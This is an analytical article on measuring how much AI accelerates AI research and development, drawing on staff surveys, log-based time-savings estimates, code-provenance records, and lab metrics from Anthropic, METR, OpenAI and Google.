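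Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost no details of how it conducted the Mythos Preview survey, such as the exact question or how long people spent answering. Anthropic has since given more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger Zvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended survey in that system card is about Mythos rather than Opus 4.7.

### A survey that leaned towards one answer

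Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 survey to assess whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's judgement. It asked them whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software around the model) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Of the 16 staff surveyed, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

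Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as a very low estimate of their own uplift. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

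METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February risk report, found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even if every researcher had chosen that answer, a wide range of risk would have remained possible.

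According to the survey's opening line, staff answers were a main input to "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards tied to this capability. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought both the title and this framing could bias staff towards answers that implied a less capable model.

Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the five follow-ups and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Anthropic did not follow up with anyone who had mistakenly answered "unlikely", so the procedure could correct errors in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative response. An accurate summary would have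 been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this mainly on its own tests and the model's months in public use. It wrote that the survey provided little evidence either way.

These faults mostly concern the replacement question, but the same 16 people estimated their uplift on the same form. If the framing led them to play down the model's abilities, their uplift estimates may be too low. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI sped them up, which suggests an error in the opposite direction. Nobody can tell from the published answers which effect was larger.

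### Speed and value

METR ran its own survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so people with strong views on AI may be heavily overrepresented.

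The survey separated a change in speed from a change in value. Speed meant how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. Value meant whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable, and METR asked about it in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of the respondent, all without AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
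- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. METR illustrates how such a gap can arise with an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website of little importance, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week's work goes no faster than before, but the speed-up for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, close to Anthropic's fourfold median.

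METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value. It was also surprised by two comparisons among the value answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's value should also say that they would have produced half of it without AI, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. The number of copies should usually exceed the number of months, because splitting work between people adds overhead, but it did not clearly do so. The months and copies questions roughly correspond to Greenblatt's serial and parallel labour acceleration. People who give similar answers to both may be reporting a general impression of how useful AI is, whatever the wording.

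Respondents answered the same question about three dates. They put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial wrongly expected at that time.

People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at startups reported larger gains, as did users of Claude Code and Codex. METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group. They may know from METR's research how easily people overestimate AI's help and have corrected for it, or they may have corrected too much. AI may also be less suited to their work, or they may have less room to switch to tasks where it helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Selection may have contributed too. METR's staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond than strangers, so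 enthusiasts probably made up a smaller share of the group.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It examined public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their accounts didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this had raised the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information about the other two.

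### Could the fourfold figure be a serial acceleration?

Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's fourfold figure is a serial labour acceleration, which would have to cover meetings as well as coding. He believes well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question would put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4. His own informed guess is 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he gives no calculation for it.

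Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. The hypothetical team of ten spent half its time on code before AI, so even if AI wrote code instantly, the team would be only twice as fast. To make the team four times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the other half of its work, for example by making coding ten times as fast and everything else 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges the same constraint in its own work, writing that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code.

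One reply to Greenblatt's essay was that the average speed-up of individual employees does not determine the overall speed-up. Suppose a project needs one week of work from each of two colleagues, one after the other. If AI makes the first seven times as fast and does not help the second, their average speed-up is 4, but the project takes 1.14 weeks instead of two, a speed-up of only 1.75. Someone responding in the same thread accepted the point but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap.

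Another commenter suggested that speeding up only some activities could bring larger gains with each new model, and that these gains could later ease the remaining bottlenecks. That may be a reason to expect more acceleration in future, but it would not raise the March figure.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, but still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. Greenblatt could accept that and keep his estimate, since core work is only part of what a laboratory does and the claim covers only some of the staff.

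The survey median of 4 is about 2.6 times Greenblatt's 1.55. Two corrections from METR's research could together explain this gap. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for that would reduce 4 to 2.7. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value, and correcting for that as well leaves about 1.2 to 1.8. This makes Greenblatt's guess plausible but does not confirm it. Both corrections are based on people other than Anthropic's respondents, and those in the first trial used much weaker tools. Anthropic's question also already tried to exclude projects that staff would not otherwise have taken on.

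### Where the guesses go wrong

People probably remember AI's successes more easily than the sessions where it helped little or not at all. In one success, an Anthropic engineer whose training jobs were crashing had Claude find the cause and confirm a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two to three days. Suppose an engineer has five tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI finishes one of them in an hour but saves no time on the rest. The total falls from 50 hours to 41, a speed-up of 1.22, but the engineer may well remember the task that went ten times faster.

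Tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick also distort the estimate. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. If overseeing the work took a month, this would count as a 48-fold speed-up. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened without AI. The wording of the March poll should exclude such projects. It is less likely to exclude the extra charts and checks that people now add to their usual projects, and METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents do count these.

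Memories of working without AI also fade. One Anthropic employee had not written any code personally for about five months. It isn't clear whether this leads people to overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated it, while South Korean chatbot users who went without chatbots for four days seem to have underestimated it. After its later trial, METR (2026) warned that the very high speed-ups some developers reported could be quite unreliable.

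### Asking better questions

For surveys on whether AI could replace researchers, METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage. It also wants companies to report how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. For surveys on uplift, METR mainly advises asking about value instead of speed.

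There is less agreement about whom to ask. METR suggests managers and people who study productivity, since they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost. Redwood Research's Greenblatt prefers employees who understand exactly how the kinds of uplift differ and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. He adds that, ideally, an outside organisation would question employees, managers and leaders in the same way at every company. Managers see what a whole team delivers, including delays that no single engineer notices, but new staff and chips have arrived along with the AI tools, and managers may credit AI with the effects of all three. An engineer thinking about last week's tasks is less likely to make that mistake.

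Surveying the same people repeatedly would help check whether their answers are consistent. If respondents who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 report 2x when that month comes, either AI has improved less than they expected or their sense of scale has shifted. METR would like to repeat its survey with the same participants, and would like to see a similar survey inside the major AI companies.

METR also asked people what AI access was worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it relied on Claude to estimate the salaries and partly because most of the benefit goes to employers. It suggests asking employers what the access is worth to them, and asking employees to name the payment for which they would give up AI for a month, with some of them then having to do so. Anyone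 who exaggerated AI's value would risk missing a payment they would have accepted. Those who lost access would also go through a small ablation period.

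## Estimating time savings from usage logs and task samples

Usage logs let analysts estimate time savings without relying on people's memories. AI companies can store what users typed and what the model produced, so an analyst can take a task that someone did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The counterfactual is still a guess, usually generated by an AI model, but it concerns one task at a time.

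The analyst samples sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken unaided, subtracts the time the person spent on it with AI, and multiplies the saving by how often such tasks occur. Adding up the savings gives the total. Here is the calculation for an invented engineer who works 40 hours a week, 16 of them with AI:

| Kind of task | Tasks per week | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI | Hours saved per week |
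|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Writing analysis scripts | 4 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Rewriting a large program | 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The logged tasks would have taken 52 hours by hand instead of 16, so AI made them 3.25 times as fast. The engineer spent the other 24 hours without AI, in meetings, planning and reading results. The whole week would have taken 76 hours by hand instead of 40, so AI sped it up by a factor of 1.9. In Greenblatt's terms, this is a current work acceleration.

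### A hundred thousand conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies the method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed and how many minutes the user spent. Anthropic then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations, and took the median times for each task.

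By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI reduced that time by about 80%. The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

Anthropic tested the estimates of unaided time in two ways. Rewording the question hardly changed the answers, so the estimates are consistent, though they could still be wrong. Anthropic also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates with recorded working times for 1,000 software tasks. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Doubling all of Claude's estimates would leave this correlation unchanged but double every estimated speed-up, so the correlation can't be used to detect that kind of error. Claude tended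 to overestimate times, especially for short tasks, but underestimated them for long ones.

The estimates of time spent with AI were not tested this way. Claude could read the conversation but could not see what the user did afterward. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, ranging from 56% to less than zero, perhaps because of this unseen work or because the trials used older models.

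To estimate the effect on the US economy, Anthropic weighted each task's gain by the time workers spend on it and by their occupation's share of total wages. It assumed no gain for tasks missing from the sample. If everyone adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Making individual tasks five times as fast would thus raise productivity across the economy by only about 20% over the decade.

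In January, Anthropic (2026) added a measure of how often Claude succeeds. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a third-party summary, allowing for failures reduces the extra growth to 1.2 percentage points a year with data from Claude.ai. The figure is 1.0 with data from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, because the tasks there are harder. This adjustment alone lowers the original estimate by a third to nearly half.

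### Seven people's coding transcripts

METR (2026) applied the method to work closer to AI research. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. To measure the time people spent, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window in which someone wrote to three agents counted only once, so running agents in parallel increased the estimated time savings.

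OpenAI's GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same output. METR told it to exclude time for rejected or abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs the agents had introduced. A failed attempt therefore lowers the estimated time savings, because the person's time on it still counts.

| Staff member | Main agents running at once (average) | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Time savings factor |
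|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 19 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 18 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

The median factor is 3.9, but pooling everyone's hours gives about 8, because A accounts for about half of those hours. A's figures imply that one month's work would have taken about 3,400 hours by hand, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Some of that work was probably not worth that much effort.

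METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 estimates by its staff. The two sets typically agreed to within a factor of two or three, with a correlation of 0.83, and most of GPT-5's estimates were higher. Because the staff estimates were also guesses rather than recorded times, this check could not detect errors that people and the model share. METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days. All their answers were below the log-based estimates, even though developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

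The ten-minute windows could overestimate or underestimate the time people spend. They count ten minutes for someone who glances at an agent and types one line, but none for someone who spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing.

Epoch AI adapted the method to pull requests for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had only the code changes and their metadata, not the transcripts, so it used commit dates to infer which days people had worked on each request. It then spread the hours evenly over those days. It had no actual working times to check this against. Pull requests also leave out sessions that produced no code to submit.

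### From faster tasks to a faster week

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times as fast that part has become. If AI makes half of a 40-hour job ten times as fast, the job takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. The half that AI did not improve now takes 20 of those 22 hours. Anthropic called its code-review bottleneck a textbook example of the law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

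Logs make it easy to get p wrong, because they record how people divide their time now, not how they divided it before AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours in meetings and four hours coding with Claude Code, four times as fast as by hand. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 4 + 16 = 20 hours, so the speed-up is 20 / 8 = 2.5. Entering p = 0.5 in Amdahl's law gives only 1.6. Both calculations are correct, but for different baselines. If the researcher did today's work by hand, coding would take 80% of the time, and p = 0.8 also gives 2.5. The 1.6 is right if coding took half of the day before AI and the researcher still needs the same mix of coding and meetings.

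People can also change the mix. In an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used a Cobb-Douglas formula in which output rises by M^β, where M is the growth in the amount of code and β is the share of time people spend on coding. The formula assumes that extra code is useful but that each addition is worth less than the last. Three ways of combining the same tenfold speed-up in coding give very different totals:

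| Assumption | Overall factor |
|---|---|
| Coding took half the time before AI, and people keep the old mix of work (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 |
| Coding still takes half the time, and extra code has diminishing value (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 |
| Coding still takes half the time, and all the code is worth the time it would have taken by hand | 5.5 |

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, about half a working week. The last row shows the estimate an analyst would get by adding up time savings from logs. It is the least plausible of the three because it gives full value to code that people write only because AI makes it quick to write.

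### Tasks created by AI

Suppose the engineer in this example would not have written two of the four analysis scripts without AI. Those two scripts together took two hours with AI and would have taken ten by hand, so they were worth between two and ten hours of the engineer's time, and the speedup factor for the week is between 1.7 and 1.9.

In one of METR's checks, a staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time needed to do all eight by hand. If it had no value, a savings factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened.

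The highest factor in any of A's transcripts was 196. A had typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, a task GPT-5 estimated would take 785 minutes by hand. Without AI, A might have tried three or four of the tools and picked one. The evaluation was probably useful, but it did not save A 13 hours.

This error can grow as models improve. When tasks take less time, people add ones they previously valued too little to do. The savings factor could then double while the value of people's work rises only slightly.

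### What the logs leave out

Transcripts end before much of the checking begins. In Anthropic's averages, a task that would take 90 minutes by hand takes 18 minutes with AI. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking the result, the speed-up falls from 5 times to about 2.4 times. If one result in three is useless and the user has to do the task by hand, the average time rises by another 30 minutes and the speed-up falls to about 1.3 times. Time spent on colleagues' reviews and on fixing bugs that surface weeks later would lower it further.

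The invented engineer's 24 hours without AI may likewise include four hours of checking and repairing AI output. That work exists only because of AI, so the range for the week would fall to between 1.6 and 1.8. With Greenblatt's central constants, overall AI progress would then be 20% to 25% faster.

METR regards its factors as soft upper bounds, both for the tasks people did with Claude Code and for their work as a whole. That is reasonable when the logs cover the work where AI helps most, the estimates of unaided time tend to be too high, and people would have skipped many of the tasks without AI. All three conditions seem to have applied to METR's staff.

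The method can also underestimate time savings. If METR's hypothetical researcher spent two of the four hours outside Claude Code using a chatbot that made that work ten times faster, the speed-up for the whole day would be 4.75-fold, higher than the fourfold speed-up in the coding logs. Models that underestimate how long large tasks take will also underestimate the savings on them. Estimates are usually based on how long a skilled professional would take, but the user may lack those skills. A specialist would be faster than that professional at familiar work, but a biologist building a website by hand would be much slower and might never finish.

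### Measures of research work inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have used their internal records to measure how much research work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

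Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 90% as work on which Claude collaborates with staff, but that figure includes the 26% that Claude leads.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to do the rating. Written records probably capture an agent's coding better than they capture a conversation in which two researchers decide what to try next. If so, the index overstates AI's share of the total work.

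The levels describe who does the work, not how much time AI saves. Suppose the shares refer to the time the work would take by hand, and AI makes the 26% that Claude leads ten times as fast. If the rest is no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.3. If AI also doubles the speed of the 64% on which it only collaborates, the overall speed-up is 2.2. If supervising Claude takes as long as doing the work by hand, AI saves no time. If the index instead counted tasks, and the tasks that Claude leads would take an hour each by hand while the others would take five, then 26% of the tasks would be less than 7% of the work measured in hours.

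The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, but that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates exclude tasks with unclear outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

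The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for tasks that agents complete on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate at which agents finished tasks alone was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, but an agent that can't finish a task alone may still finish it with help.

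Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in its agents' success rate may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If agents always complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their overall success rate rises from 26% to 44% when the share of easy tasks grows from 10% to 40%. The bias could also go the other way, since OpenAI saw researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks in September, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

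A large increase in an agent's success rate can also produce a much smaller increase in a researcher's output. Suppose a task takes six hours by hand, and a researcher spends half an hour instructing an agent and checking its result, then does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 13%, the average task takes 5.7 hours, a speed-up of 1.05. At 35%, it takes 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.36. Nearly tripling the success rate therefore lets the researcher complete only about 30% more such tasks in the same time.

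How long agents run is an even poorer guide to time saved, because an agent may spend hours repeating a step or pursuing an idea that fails. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every human workday. By October, according to Infobae, each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, or about 8 per working day in a five-day week. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but acknowledges that its computing power had grown significantly too.

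Survey answers from OpenAI's researchers suggest a much smaller benefit than the running time does. OpenAI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If six people with these agents are worth as much as ten without them, the parallel labour acceleration is about 1.7. When asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's supply.

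## Tracing which code, experiments and ideas came from AI

A laboratory's records can also help analysts find out which parts of a project AI produced. Provenance is a record of whether a person or an AI system originated a piece of code, an experiment or an idea. A complete record would cover every stage of a project:

| Item | What the record would hold |
|---|---|
| Line of code | The person or model that wrote it, the session it came from, and any later edits |
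| Commit | Its authors, and the request or specification it carries out |
| Experiment configuration | The code version, settings and model used, and who chose them |
| Analysis | The data and scripts behind a conclusion, and who drew it |
| Research idea | Who suggested it, in reply to what, and who rejected the alternatives |

Code is the easiest to trace because developers save it with software that keeps every version. Ideas are the hardest because many begin in conversations that nobody writes down.

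### Ways of recording authorship

Editor telemetry records what developers do as they write code. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) describes logs that cover individual edits, pasted code, reviews and fixes. Such logs can distinguish characters that a developer typed from those that a model suggested and the developer accepted. They can miss changes that an agent makes to files from the command line, unless the company also logs its agents.

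A common sign of AI help in committed code is a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that names an AI tool as co-author. Trailers are reliable where they exist. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) checked 500 commits that named an agent as author or co-author and found no mistaken attributions.

A missing trailer is weak evidence that a commit was made without AI. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, the default setting for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases, and such a change can make AI's share seem to jump overnight. In one case from the same study, the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a contribution of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The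 contributor claimed to have used AI only for autocompletion, and no commit named an agent, so the records could not show who was right.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without the trailers, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories. About 6% of the test commits came from agents, as did only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the study had to count unsigned AI commits as human. The detectors relied mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one, so a developer who rewrites the message removes much of the evidence. *AgenTag* (2026) likewise found that the code itself adds almost nothing to attribution.

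*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better score of 97.2%, but its software only had to identify which of five agents had submitted a change already known to come from one of them. Companies that want to know AI's share therefore need to record authorship as the work is done, because they can't reliably reconstruct it later.

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, traces AI-written code line by line. Each time an agent edits a file, the tool marks the new lines as AI-written and links them to the session, where a colleague can look up the request behind them. Lines that the developer changes by hand count as human. The labels can still be wrong. Git AI's older documentation warned that AI code lost its label when someone pasted it elsewhere, and that formatting programs, which only tidy the layout, could cause AI lines to be relabelled as human.

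*SWE-chat* (2026) used a similar tool to collect almost 18,000 coding sessions linked to commits, though only from early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for such records. For each range of lines, it can store the model, a link to the conversation, and whether the origin was human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both an AI-written function in which a person corrected one typo and a function that a person mostly rewrote, so two companies using the same format could report very different shares of AI-written code. A draft by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines authorship with a replay of the session, which would let a reader see how much the person changed. No one seems to have independently tested how accurately these tools label individual lines yet.

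Laboratories can record experiments with trackers, programs that log the settings and results of each run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, stores four details with every result: the code version, a fingerprint of the settings, the model version, and the random seed (a number that lets someone repeat the run's random choices). These details identify exactly what ran, but not who thought of running it. A laboratory could add fields for who proposed and who approved each experiment, but staff would then have to remember where their ideas came from.

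### What Google and Anthropic count

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, wrote in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged as of May. The two figures look comparable, but the companies define them differently:

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Not stated (characters in 2024) | Lines |
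| Stage | "Approved by engineers" | Merged to production |
| Special cases | Not stated (pasted code left out in 2024) | Automatically generated code counts as not Claude's |
| AI-written code that a person edits | Not stated | Not stated |

In 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk gave an exact formula for code completion. They divided the characters that developers accepted from AI by the sum of accepted and typed characters, which came to 50% in June. But Google put AI's share of new code at 25% that October, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Google's engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI in four months, so the later figures probably follow a different rule, which Pichai's post does not explain.

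Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of merged lines that it can attribute to Claude from its records. The rest includes lines by Claude that are missing from those records and code that ordinary programs generated automatically. If automatic code made up 10% of all merged lines, Claude would have written about 89% of the remainder. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated a share of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Much of a researcher's code is of this kind, so the 80% figure may be a poor guide to AI's share of research code.

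The rules can diverge widely. Suppose that in one week an engineer accepts 2,800 lines from an agent into her editor and deletes 2,000 of them before merging. She changes a word or two in 300 of the remaining 800 lines and merges all 800 as one commit. She also types 200 lines by hand and merges them in four commits.

| What counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Lines accepted or typed in the editor | 93% |
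| Merged lines that AI first wrote | 80% |
| Merged lines that AI wrote and nobody edited | 50% |
| Commits containing AI-written code | 20% |

The gap between generated and merged code may often be larger than in this example. The makers of Git AI advertise an average of 20 generated lines for every line that reaches production.

### Dividing the credit for one idea

Suppose a researcher asks whether a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. An AI agent suggests eight possible orders, and she rejects four. The agent writes 1,900 of the 2,000 lines of code for the test and runs it. She interprets the results and adopts the best order for the next model. The agent has worked for 30 hours and the researcher for six.

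| Rule for dividing the credit | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Equal credit for four decisions: question, method, interpretation and adoption | 12.5% |
| Equal credit for those four decisions and for running the test | 30% |
| Hours worked | 83% |
| Lines of code | 95% |

If we count decisions, AI gets half the credit for the method, because the agent suggested it and the researcher selected it. Better records would not settle whether to count decisions or lines of code, because the choice depends on what one wants to know. Counting decisions helps show whether people still direct the research, while counting lines helps show how much unfamiliar code people must now review.

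A laboratory could, however, record separately who contributed the questions, methods and tests, and publish a share for each. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, kept separate records of who wrote each specification and who wrote the code. The laboratory would still have to decide where an idea begins. The researcher may have thought of her question while reading an AI summary of a paper, and the agent's eight suggestions may all have come from human papers in its training data.

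### Why origin differs from contribution

Even a perfect record of origin leaves out what would have happened without AI. Three invented events at the same laboratory show why that matters:

| Event | AI's part in the code record | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a script that an engineer would have finished an hour later | All of the script | One hour gained |
| A chatbot remarks that two datasets overlap, so a researcher cancels a month of useless experiments | None | One month gained |
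| An agent writes the code for a new method, which fails after two weeks of testing | All of the code | Up to two weeks lost |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the chatbot's remark, which produced no code. A session log might contain the remark, but it would be one sentence among thousands, and only the researcher could say that it saved a month. The team might also have learned something from the failed method, in which case the remark's benefit would be smaller.

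AI's work also leaves more records than people's work does. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs, while continuous monitoring of people is neither practical nor socially acceptable. This helps with oversight, but it means a count of recorded ideas, like Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, would tend to overstate AI's share.

Comparisons with people working alone are more informative about AI's contribution. Pichai's post also mentions a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. This is closer to a counterfactual than the 75% figure, but it is a single case that Google chose to publicise.

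Anthropic had its agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Assigning credit by who designed the experiments would give all of it to AI. But two human researchers had already closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, after about a week of work. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. This suggests that the agents contributed a lot, though the researchers might have closed more of the gap with more time. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

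### Uses of provenance records

Provenance can supply data that other methods need. In a trial or an ablation period, it can show whether people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a staggered rollout, it can help measure spillover between teams. When analysts estimate time savings from logs, they can use links between sessions and commits to separate work that reached production from discarded work.

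Tracing AI-written code can also help companies track how well it holds up, since code that someone soon has to rewrite saved less time than it first seemed to. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 public repositories and found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used the same repositories to test how much such results depend on the method. Under most methods, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

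The method mattered much more for Devin, an agent that works autonomously. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit often changes many lines. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

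The survival of code is an ambiguous sign of quality, because a script may go unedited only because nobody uses it. Defect counts are also incomplete. *Between the Commits* (2026), which examines a program written entirely by AI, notes that studies of committed code cannot detect errors that were fixed before the commit. An analyst who wants to subtract the time spent on those fixes from AI's benefit also needs the session logs.

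Finally, with line-level provenance records, an auditor could recompute a company's published share and see how much it changes under a different rule for edited code. The auditor would need some assurance that nobody had altered the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a standard for tamper-resistant records of what an AI agent did, which could provide part of that assurance. Those records would not reveal work that staff did with an unlogged tool.

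## Inferring research speed from the volume of code

Companies can also count how much code they produce. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times by the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

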